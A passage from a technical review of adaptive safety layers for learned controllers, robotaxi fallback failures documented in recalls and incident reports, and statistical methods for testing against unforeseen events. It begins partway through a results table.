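| First task, familiar dynamics | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Harder driving task | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

The adaptive threshold did better in every test. In the first task, the car always reached its goals. In the second, both filters reduced the number of goals reached per run, from 5.9 with the main policy alone to 1.2 with either filter.

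On the icy road, this method would react late, because the network's predictions stay correct until the car brakes. Huriot and colleagues suggest carrying the adjusted threshold over to later tasks with the same source of error. If the car got past the first icy obstacle without crashing, it would then approach a second one more cautiously.

### Refining the barrier function

A moving threshold leaves the underlying estimate of safety as it was. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, recompute the barrier function itself, with the aim of restoring a hard guarantee. A reachability computation from scratch is usually too slow for this, so they start from the existing function and correct it. At each point x of a grid, their program repeats

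h(x) ← min{ ℓ(x), h(x) + Δ L(x) }

Here ℓ(x) is the immediate safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. L(x) is the rate at which h changes under the best control action and the worst disturbance, and Δ is a small time step. A new obstacle changes ℓ, while weaker actuators or a stronger disturbance change L. Once the values stop changing, h describes a valid invariant set for the new conditions.

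A faster version, HJ-Patch, updates only points near the edge of the supposedly safe region. Another version first shrinks the region until it is invariant and then lets it grow again. While conditions stay constant, no update in either version increases the number of states wrongly marked as safe.

The plant may already be in one of those states when conditions change, and Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee safety in that case. For example, with the car on ice 60 m from the obstacle, the program would correctly lower h to −73.3 m, but no command could bring h back above zero in time.

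The method worked well in experiments where there was still time. In simulation, a ground robot discovered obstacles through a sensor of limited range, and HJ-Patch avoided collisions in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor. A new computation from scratch was too slow and led to collisions. In two experiments with real drones, the researchers compared the filter with a version that received no news of the change:

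| Surprise | With updates | Without updates |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle hidden behind another one | 10 of 10 succeeded | 0 of 10 |
| Fan blowing across a narrow passage | 9 of 10 succeeded | 0 of 10 |

After the drone detected the hidden obstacle, the new function settled in less than two seconds. The braking car covers 40 m in two seconds, so with the same delay it would need to detect the ice while still 173 m from the obstacle. The delay might be shorter for a car with only two state variables.

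These trials are some of the best evidence for adaptive safety layers, but they depended on extensive preparation. An external motion capture system measured the drone's position, and the researchers simulated its other sensors. Before the wind test, they fitted disturbance bounds to different fan speeds, and a simulated flow sensor gave the filter information about the wind. The engineers had therefore anticipated the wind, although it was new to the filter. The method also requires an accurate model of the plant and has run during operation on systems with at most four state variables.

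### Exploring when no action is certified

A filter that accounts for uncertainty in its model may find no action it can certify as safe. Most designs then rely on a backup controller. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) instead use the remaining time to learn about the plant.

Their controller models the plant with a Gaussian process. For every action, the model gives a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of dh/dt, the barrier function's rate of change. If some actions meet the barrier condition even on the pessimistic estimate, the filter picks the one closest to the main controller's proposal. If none does, the controller takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, holds it for a short interval Δt, measures the result, updates the model and checks again. Either the action raises h as fast as estimated, or the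 measurement shows that the estimate was too high. Bandit algorithms, which choose among options with unknown payoffs, use the same principle.

Under the theorem, the plant stays in its safe set with a chosen probability if measurements come fast enough. The model needs at most N measurements before an action passes the pessimistic test, and h can fall only at a limited rate. The controller must therefore complete N intervals before h can reach zero. The paper's printed condition on Δt has the inequality reversed, since its text and argument require short intervals.

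The method's main assumption is that in every state, some action satisfies the barrier condition with a small margin. The engineer must also supply a valid barrier function in advance. Neither condition holds on the icy road 60 m from the obstacle, because even full braking is too weak and the barrier function for dry roads is no longer valid. The method is also designed for a plant that is unknown but constant. A Gaussian process trained on dry roads would make wrong predictions on ice with low uncertainty, so even its pessimistic estimate would classify dangerous actions as safe, and the controller would not start exploring.

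Capone and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, without any prior model of its dynamics. The filter often found no certified action during the first six seconds, but the car kept a safe gap. In the second, a quadrotor needed about two seconds before it could hover without further exploration. In 100 runs at each of several measurement rates, the method failed less often than random exploration, although it still failed at low rates.

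These illustrated runs used 100,000 measurements per second, while the drone controller Neural-Fly runs 50 times a second. The simulated quadrotor could command a thrust acceleration of up to 15,000. If the unit is m/s², this is about 1,500 times gravity, which makes a safe action much easier to find than on a real drone.

### A disturbance observer on a fixed-wing aircraft

*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, September 2026) combines a learned controller with a filter that measures what its model leaves out. A conventional controller keeps the simulated aircraft stable. A neural network uses the current and three previous observations to adjust 12 numbers that describe errors in the aerodynamic model. Domain randomisation exposed the network to many such errors in training. The filter keeps roll and pitch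 within 30° and limits the rates of rotation.

A filter with a fixed disturbance bound must always allow for the largest disturbance. The new design instead uses a disturbance observer, which estimates the present disturbance from the gap between predicted and measured rotation. If the disturbance never changes faster than some rate d, and the observer has gain Λ, the estimation error shrinks to at most

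d/Λ

The filter then needs a margin only for this error and for the time the observer takes to settle. If the disturbance changes by at most 0.5 units per second and the gain is 5 per second, the remaining error is at most 0.1 units. However, the observer estimates only the current disturbance, so a car that measured the slope beneath it could still meet a steeper one before it stopped.

The learned controller and the filter can also work against each other. Suppose the braking car's filter slows it to 15 m/s while an adaptive controller is set to follow a reference model at 20 m/s. The controller would adapt as if extra drag had caused the difference and apply more throttle. Raguse and colleagues prevent this with pseudo control hedging, which applies the filter's correction to the reference model as well. The reference then slows with the vehicle, and the controller adapts only to real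 disturbances. When the researchers removed hedging, the adaptive parameters grew until they reached their fixed limits.

The evidence is one simulated flight with changes of heading, altitude and speed. The conventional controller alone followed the pitch commands poorly and exceeded the roll limit. The full design tracked all commands accurately except at about 35 s and 65 s, when the filter intervened because the commands would have taken the aircraft beyond its limits.

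The proof requires that the disturbance have a limited size and rate of change, and that the control surfaces be able to counteract it. A jammed elevator could violate both requirements. Ice causes a similar problem for the car. To decelerate at 6 m/s² with λ = 0.25, the controller would have to command 24 m/s², four times the brakes' limit.

### Proved, tested or asserted

All five designs replace a fixed assumption with a weaker one, and an unforeseen event can violate the weaker one too.

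| Design | What adapts | What must still hold | Evidence about surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Runtime Learning Machine* | Teacher's linear model, target and gain | Small model mismatch, working hardware | Proof for small mismatch; five chosen faults on a robot |
| Huriot and colleagues | Switching threshold | Learned safety values track real danger | Proof about average errors; random speed and steering in simulation |
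| Tonkens and colleagues | Barrier function | Accurate model, timely sensing, a state that is still recoverable | Proof for the settled function; hidden obstacle and fan with real drones |
| Capone and colleagues | Model of the plant | A safe action in every state, a valid barrier function, fast measurements | Proof with a chosen probability; two simulations |
| Raguse and colleagues | Disturbance estimate and learned correction | A disturbance that is bounded, changes slowly enough and can be counteracted | Proof for the observer's error; one simulated flight |

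None of these works proves that its design tolerates unknown unknowns in general. The proofs cover events that nobody listed, provided the effects stay within the stated bounds. For example, a teacher that tolerates a small mismatch does so whether mud, wear or a loose panel causes it. The tests add evidence about particular faults that the experimenters chose. Neither the proofs nor the tests support a claim that a design tolerates events outside both the bounds and the tested faults.

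### Adapt the safety layer or keep it fixed?

In the Fraunhofer essay *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), safety engineer Mario Trapp argues for safeguards that adapt to the current situation, because a fixed safeguard has to cover the worst case at all times. His main example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated driving that includes minimum distances between cars. The rules depend on an assumed maximum deceleration, which should differ between dry, wet and snowy roads. If one value is used for all roads, an optimistic value is dangerous on snow and a pessimistic one makes the car needlessly slow on dry roads.

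A fixed safety layer avoids the risk that adaptation will remove protection that was working. The faulty sensor that made the adaptive braking program set λ to 2 on a dry road would cause the same error in an adaptive safety layer, and the car would hit the obstacle at 14 m/s. A fixed layer is also easier to verify. Fraunhofer concedes that safety becomes harder to assure as more responsibility moves from engineers to the system.

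Wrongly loosening the layer's rules is riskier than wrongly tightening them, because it may remove the car's last protection. When the layer is too strict, the car usually just loses time, although needless hard braking can also cause a crash. It therefore makes sense to let the layer tighten its rules on weak evidence but loosen them only on strong evidence, and never beyond a fixed limit. A limit of λ = 1 would have prevented the crash with the faulty sensor.

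A brake test illustrates the limits of such evidence. Suppose the layer starts with the value for ice, so at 20 m/s it must start braking with at least 133 m left to stop. Before reaching that point, it tests the brakes at 3 m/s², and the car slows at that full rate. The tyres can evidently deliver 3 m/s² on this road, so the layer can wait until 67 m remain. It cannot yet wait until 33 m remain, because real tyres might start to slip under harder braking. The result also applies only to the stretch of road where the car tested its brakes.

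Fraunhofer recommends starting with variants that engineers have prepared and checked in advance, each with conditions for its use. For example, if cold air disrupts the sensor that measures how fast a car turns, the car can switch to a less accurate estimate and adjust the components that depend on it. More demanding systems could switch between whole safety concepts. A small passenger shuttle might stop for any nearby pedestrian when moving faster than 5 km/h. From a standstill in a crowd, it could creep forward while monitoring whether people notice it and make way.

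Prepared variants are easier to verify than a layer that can take any form, but they cover only the conditions someone thought of. The designs that recompute a model or a barrier function can respond to a wider range of changes, but their guarantees are weaker while they do so. Trapp argues that in either case people should decide how much risk is acceptable, and that the system should follow rules they derive from that decision.

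## Deciding when to stop and when to ask a person

The braking car is safe once it stops, but a driverless taxi that stops on a busy road can still cause a crash, block an ambulance or strand its passengers, and it has no driver to move it. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what it should do when it can't continue its trip. In that case, it should enter a stable state, usually a stop, which engineers call the minimal risk condition.

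The standards body SAE International classifies a vehicle as level 4 if, within its operational design domain, it can handle failures and reach a safe stop without a driver. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to specify how safe that stop, called the minimal risk condition, must be at a minimum. He thinks a car that waits for remote help in an active lane, where a human driver would not stop, arguably belongs in level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

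### What each fallback assumes

A driverless car in difficulty has four main options:

| Fallback | What it assumes about the surroundings | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly | The hazard is less dangerous at low speed | Deep water |
| Pull over | There is free space nearby, and the way to it is clear | A person lying under the car |
| Stop in the lane | Other drivers can see the car in time, and nobody urgently needs the lane | A stop just beyond a bend |
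| Ask a remote worker | Waiting is safe, the connection works, someone is free, and that person can see enough to answer correctly | A power cut across a city |

The risk of stopping in the lane depends mostly on the traffic behind. Suppose a car stops beyond a bend on a motorway, and a driver travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) first sees it from 80 m away. With a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the driver needs 120 m to stop and hits the car at about 22 m/s. On a city street at 10 m/s, the same driver would need only 23 m to stop, so the stopped car is mainly an obstruction.

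A remote worker usually gives the car information or advice while its software continues to drive, which is called remote assistance. This keeps a slow connection out of the control loop, but the car has to act safely while it waits for an answer.

Much of the public evidence about these choices comes from recall reports, which companies must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive. The companies write the reports themselves, so the stated causes are their own findings.

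### A pull-over and a flooded road

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging the woman about 6 m. That November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, acknowledged that the car should have stayed where it was, and changed the software to keep cars stationary after certain collisions.

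Pulling over after a minor side collision is normally sensible because it gets the car out of traffic. But it is safe only if the software has located everyone near the car. If the car has hit a pedestrian and its sensors can no longer locate that person, staying still is safer, even if the car blocks the road.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had the opposite problem on 20 April 2026, when an empty car in San Antonio did not stop for a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The water swept it into a creek. Electrek (2026) reports that crews recovered the car days later, and that another flood incident had occurred in the city about two weeks earlier.

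The detector had found the hazard, but the car responded wrongly. As with a monitor's alarm, the right response depends on how much harm it is likely to prevent and how much it causes. If there is a 10% chance that the water is too deep, the car should stop if driving into deep water is more than ten times as harmful as stopping. Slowing down is a good way to prepare for a stop, because gradual braking is less likely to surprise the driver behind, but it does not change the chance that the water is too deep, so it is a poor substitute for stopping.

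The report doesn't explain why the software let the car continue. Since the defect affected only "higher speed roadways", the designers may have wanted to avoid stopping the car in fast traffic.

Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. On the day of the incident, it had already changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding is more likely. This interim remedy shrinks the operational design domain but does not change how the car responds to water, so it would not help if a water main burst on a sunny day. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May, and NHTSA (2026) also listed it as under development.

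### When two sensible rules conflict

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus, as it should.
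2. Another feature checked whether the car was holding up a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or a school bus.
3. A software release dated 20 August had changed how the car predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that the car was in the way.
4. The car then moved off to clear the way, while the bus was still displaying its signals.

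Both rules are sensible, and both existed before the August release. An update to a third component, the predictions, brought them into conflict. Waymo found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected systems so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over making way.

A fixed ranking like this resolves one conflict and may create another. If an ambulance comes up behind the stopped car, for example, the car might be right to move slightly aside even while the bus is loading. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly as rules are added. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a change to any component that supplies their inputs can affect many of them. Engineers can test each rule separately and still miss a situation in which two rules require different actions.

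A similar conflict sent cars into construction zones on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps without recognising them. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

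Elliot Slade, who was riding in one of these cars and could not stop it himself, said that it accelerated to 70 mph (113 km/h) in the closed lane and that nobody answered his call for help (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo suspended freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 systems and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also made remote assistance more available to cars that entered a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

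The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesman said these incidents came after corrective action for those in May.

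Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It suspended freeway driving in its other markets and issued a new recall for all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy. As with the flood, the company's quickest effective response was to keep its cars away from the situation.

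### A wrong answer from a remote worker

School bus incidents also continued after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, Topka (2025) mentions 19 documented incidents and asks whether the company would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo refused because it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

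One later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

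The car was right to stop and ask for help, but a wrong answer then overrode its safe decision to stop. Several human drivers at the scene made the same mistake. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had no automated driving system, judging by the account's description of them as passenger vehicles.

A car could treat a remote answer as evidence and weigh it against what its own sensors show. Suppose the car's software is 90% sure that the bus has active signals, and remote workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

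(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

That probability is far too high for the car to drive past children. The car could keep waiting and ask a second worker. If that worker also answered "No", the probability would fall to about 0.4%. The delay is minor compared with the harm it might prevent. The car can act on a single answer that makes it more cautious, for the same reason that an adaptive safety layer can tighten its rules on weaker evidence than it needs to loosen them.

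People on the road can also give instructions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. An officer's instruction usually still applies when a lorry passes in front of them, so the software has to retain it. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

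In the same month, NHTSA began to examine whether the school bus remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo completed the update. The update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but the counts alone aren't enough to tell whether it reduced the rate without knowing how often Waymo cars met school buses before and after it.

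### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm their decision first, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that the delayed answers added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

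The effect is easy to underestimate because the same team of remote workers can be more than large enough on a normal day. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car sends one request every five hours, and a worker needs 30 seconds to answer. On average, the requests keep fewer than two workers busy. If the team has ten workers and requests arrive independently, all ten would be busy about 0.001% of the time, so cars would almost never wait.

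Now suppose that a power cut makes each car send a request after every 20 minutes of driving. Without delays, the fleet would send about 49 requests a minute, but ten workers can answer only 20. A queue forms and grows until enough cars are standing still to bring the rate of new requests down to 20 a minute. In the long run, the time from one request by a car to its next is

1,000 cars / 20 requests per minute = 50 minutes.

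Each car drives for 20 of every 50 minutes and waits for the other 30, so about 600 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment. Together they block the streets, even though each car may be following a cautious rule.

The company in this example could have avoided the queue by employing 25 workers instead of 10, or by reducing the number of requests. If each car sent only one request per hour of driving, the fleet would send fewer than 17 a minute, and the ten workers could keep up. Waymo chose to reduce requests and began to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. The cars now rely more on their software, which is reasonable if the software handles dark signals well, but the change removes a check in cases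 where it does not.

Answering requests in order of arrival can also waste time. Some of the stopped cars blocked other robotaxis, and Smith notes that the operator may have to free particular cars before the others can move. Helping the car at the front of a blocked lane first might release ten cars behind it. Smith also considered whether the power cut could have caused the jam by disrupting wireless communications, or whether the cars' software could have rejected the workers' suggestions. Waymo later attributed the jam to the backlog.

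Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. This fleet-wide fallback has to begin while parking spaces are still free and roads are still passable. An operator could start it automatically when the average wait for an answer passes some limit, instead of letting each car continue until it needs help.

### One fault in many cars

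The cars in San Francisco shared software as well as an environment, and shared software can make cars fail together even when nothing unusual happens around them. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan, China. Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*, reports that some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step into heavy traffic. One passenger could not get through to customer service at first. Some cars had light collisions, but no passenger injuries were reported.

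The preliminary finding was a "system failure", which explains very little. The cars depend on a central management system as well as their onboard computers, so a fault in the central system is a plausible cause. If that is what happened, a backup controller in each car could still have pulled the car over safely, provided the controller could work without the central system.

The average failure rate understates the harm from a shared fault, because a shared fault can stop many cars at once. If 100 cars break down on 100 different days, one recovery crew can deal with them. If they all break down in the same minute, the crew needs 50 hours at half an hour per car, and it has to get through traffic blocked by the other cars. Breakdowns can therefore seriously disrupt one city and be a minor nuisance in another with the same rate per mile.

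Shared software also lets a company apply the lesson of one incident to every vehicle, whereas a human driver who learns to avoid flooded roads does not teach thousands of others. Waymo restricted its whole fleet within a day of the San Antonio flood and installed the school bus update in less than two weeks.

Companies can limit the risk of a new release by installing it in a few cars first. This works well for finding common problems, but rare ones take longer to appear. If each car encounters a situation once in 1,000 days, a trial with 30 cars will encounter it about once a month, while a fleet of 3,000 will encounter it three times a day. Waymo's August release with the school bus defect was in broad use by mid-September, and the first incident the company identified happened on 22 September.

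### Waymo's crash record

These incidents come from a fleet that appears to crash much less often than human drivers. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers, and 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (a reduction of about 92%), according to Axios.

In a 2025 study, Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers. They counted Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and divided them by the miles driven. For human drivers, they used police records from the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive and for injury crashes not reported to police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did.

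The comparison is good evidence about ordinary city driving. It covers tens of millions of miles, and the difference is too large for chance or small adjustment errors to explain. But the authors work for the company, and their human benchmark left out freeways, where the construction-zone incidents later occurred. Deaths are also so rare that proving a lower death rate would take far more driving.

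Injury statistics also miss most of the failures in this section. A car that passes a school bus illegally, drives through a closed lane or blocks a fire engine appears in them only if a crash injures someone. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of reported incidents, including robotaxis that obstructed the emergency response to a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo told CNN that such incidents make up a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. A robotaxi could still be more likely than a human driver to stop in front of an ambulance, even if it is much less likely to hit someone.

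An average over past miles is also a poor guide to the risk of an event that affects the whole fleet. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over some distance and the robotaxis had one, a reduction of 95%. If a shared fault then caused five serious crashes in one evening, the reduction would drop to 70%. The robotaxis would still have the better record, but the 95% figure would not have predicted those five crashes.

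### Which of these events were unforeseen?

Hardly any of these situations were unknown unknowns. Floods, roadworks, school buses and power cuts are ordinary parts of driving, and the designers had clearly thought about several of them. The software had a rule for dark signals, recognised the flood water as a possible hazard and stopped for school buses. The problem was usually how the software responded to a situation its designers had anticipated.

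The interactions were less obvious. Engineers would have needed some imagination to predict that a new way of forecasting other vehicles' movements would make a car drive past a school bus, or that a pedestrian would be under a car whose software had registered a side collision. But they could have included both in a systematic search for conflicts between rules and errors in their inputs. The cause of the Wuhan failure is too unclear to classify.

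Repeated incidents belong in a different category. After Phoenix, Waymo knew that its cars could enter closed freeway areas, and after May it knew that they could drive between cones. The October and November incidents may have involved new details, but the type of failure was familiar. The company had fixed particular causes without making the cars reliable in construction zones generally.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would therefore have helped in few of these cases. Detecting a bus or flood water ahead is of little use if the car then follows a rule that leads to the wrong action. The cases are still relevant to unknown unknowns, because a car that meets something truly new has to rely on the same fallbacks. If those fallbacks fail in a power cut, they will probably also fail in an earthquake that cuts the power, damages roads and disrupts the mobile network.

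An operator cannot predict the details of such an emergency but can plan for lost communications, overloaded remote workers and blocked roads. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for plans that cover all three. In late 2024, about a year before the San Francisco power cut, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation also recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies".

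## Testing against events that cannot be listed

A tester can check a controller in two ways. One is to stage a situation and see whether the controller handles it, which works only for situations that somebody has thought of. The other is to operate the plant and count the failures. Unforeseen situations arise during ordinary operation, so the tester does not need to list them, but rare ones take a long time to occur.

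### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of independent trials. The probability that it gets through N trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

This drops to 5% when pN = ln 20 ≈ 3. After N trials without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that

p < 3/N

If the true rate were higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

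If the braking car makes 3,000 stops without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate is one in 1,000 stops. The limit holds even if nobody thought of ice, but it doesn't rule out a condition in which the car always crashes. Suppose one stop in 2,000 is on ice and the car crashes every time. There is a 22% chance that 3,000 random stops include no ice, so the car could pass the test. The limit would still be correct, because the car's overall crash rate of one in 2,000 is below one in 1,000, even though the car crashes whenever it brakes on ice.

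The trials must also be independent and resemble later use. If all 3,000 stops took place on ten days, they sampled only ten days of weather. Ten days without a failure show only that fewer than about 26% of days bring weather the car can't handle.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. By the same method, a single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release,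 at least for deaths and injuries.

The number of years depends on fleet size, and Google had only 55 autonomous cars at the time. In December 2025, a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. If each of Waymo's 4,488 robotaxis drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about ten months. But a fleet of that size is already carrying passengers, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to deploy it.

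Less severe harm is easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one are enough to show that a controller's injury rate is no higher. By contrast, showing that an aircraft function fails catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure.

### What a software update does to the evidence

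Strictly speaking, the miles are evidence only about the software version that drove them. A company that regularly improves its cars will release several versions in ten months, and one such release introduced the defect that made Waymo's cars pass school buses.

Even a small update can make a controller's earlier safety record much less useful. Suppose the old version drove 275 million miles without a death, and replaying the logs shows that the new version would act identically in 99% of those miles. The old record still limits the estimated risk there, but the new version has no record in the other 1%. If it now drives a million miles without a death, about 10,000 of them will involve changed behaviour, so the upper limit on the death rate in those situations is 3 per 10,000 miles. Averaged over all driving, those situations could still add as many as 300 deaths per 100 million miles.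 A million miles without a death would give the same limit if there were no earlier record.

The company can do much better by deliberately testing the changed situations. A million clean miles in those situations alone would put an upper bound of 3 deaths per 100 million miles on their contribution. Finding them all is difficult because a change to one component can cause a failure in another, as happened with Waymo's cars around school buses.

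A controller that learns in operation keeps changing, so each trial has to be a whole history of learning rather than a single mile or flight. If 30 aircraft each learn for a year without failing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that a year of learning leads to failure, however many hours the aircraft flew. Resetting the controller to its approved parameters before each flight would make every flight a separate trial again, but the controller would have to relearn each time.

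### Estimating how much is still unseen

A log of past events also contains information about events that have not happened yet. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to extract it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a log holds N events, and n₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, then

probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose a robotaxi company has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 40 kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be a new kind is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If you removed one event from the log, its kind would be missing from the other 9,999 only if the event was one of those 40. So 40 of the 10,000 events would have looked new against the rest of the log, and the next event should look new about as often.

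The company should therefore expect about four new kinds of event in the next 1,000 events, but it still knows nothing about how dangerous they will be. For example, one flooded underpass could kill someone, while four strange objects at the roadside may not matter.

The estimate also depends on how the company sorts its events. If "sofa on the road" and "ladder on the road" are separate kinds, each may appear only once. Counting both as "object on the road" gives one kind that appears twice, which lowers the estimate although the roads are the same. For safety, it makes sense to group events that call for the same response, so a sofa and a mattress can share a category, but a puddle and deep water should not. Events that neither the sensors nor a person noticed never enter the log.

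The method assumes that the next event comes from the same source as the logged ones. Suppose the 10,000 events come from a warm city and the company expands to a snowy one, where 10% of events are of winter kinds that the log has never contained. The estimate remains 0.4%, which is at least 25 times too low, and it rises slowly. If ten of the first 100 events in the new city are of new kinds, all different, the combined log gives only 50/10,100, or about 0.5%, while a separate log for the new city would give at least 10%. Companies should therefore keep separate counts for each area and season, and start a new count when something important changes, although this works only if they notice the change.

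### Holding out whole classes of fault

Testers can also create artificial surprises by keeping some faults secret from a controller's developers, and they should withhold whole classes of fault. If the braking car trained with λ (the share of the brake command that reaches the road) between 0.2 and 1, a test at λ = 0.37 only checks whether it can interpolate between familiar cases. A stuck speed sensor, or brakes that respond half a second late, is a harder test, provided that no version of the fault was used to train the controller or tune the monitor.

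An independent team should choose the classes, because developers who know what a test contains will prepare for it, even unintentionally. Each class can serve as a surprise only once. When a controller fails, its developers fix the cause, so a second test on the same fault can show that the repair worked but not that the controller has become better at handling surprises.

The number of fault classes tested matters more than the number of runs. If a controller passes 1,000 runs in each of ten classes, it has been tested on ten kinds of surprise, not 10,000. By the calculation used for the ten days of weather, up to about 26% of fault classes could still make it fail. Even this limit holds only if the team drew its ten classes at random from everything that can happen, which nobody can do.

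Two teams that work separately can estimate how much both have missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one team lists 30 classes of fault, the other lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30 classes, or 60%. If it found the same share of all classes, there are 24/0.6 = 40 in total. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate of fault classes will be too low if the teams think alike, as engineers with the same training and accident reports probably do.

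### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator lets testers look for failures actively instead of waiting for them, a method called falsification. The search program varies the conditions ξ and records the smallest safety margin in each run:

m(ξ) = min over k of D(k)

where D is the gap to the obstacle. It then looks for conditions that make m as small as possible, and any run in which m reaches zero is a failure. Take the policy that brakes fully from 40 m away at 20 m/s. At λ = 0.9 the car stops with 3 m to spare, and at λ = 1 with almost 7 m. The program can tell from these two runs that weaker brakes are more dangerous, try λ = 0.8 and find a crash. Random sampling would take far longer if weak brakes were rare.

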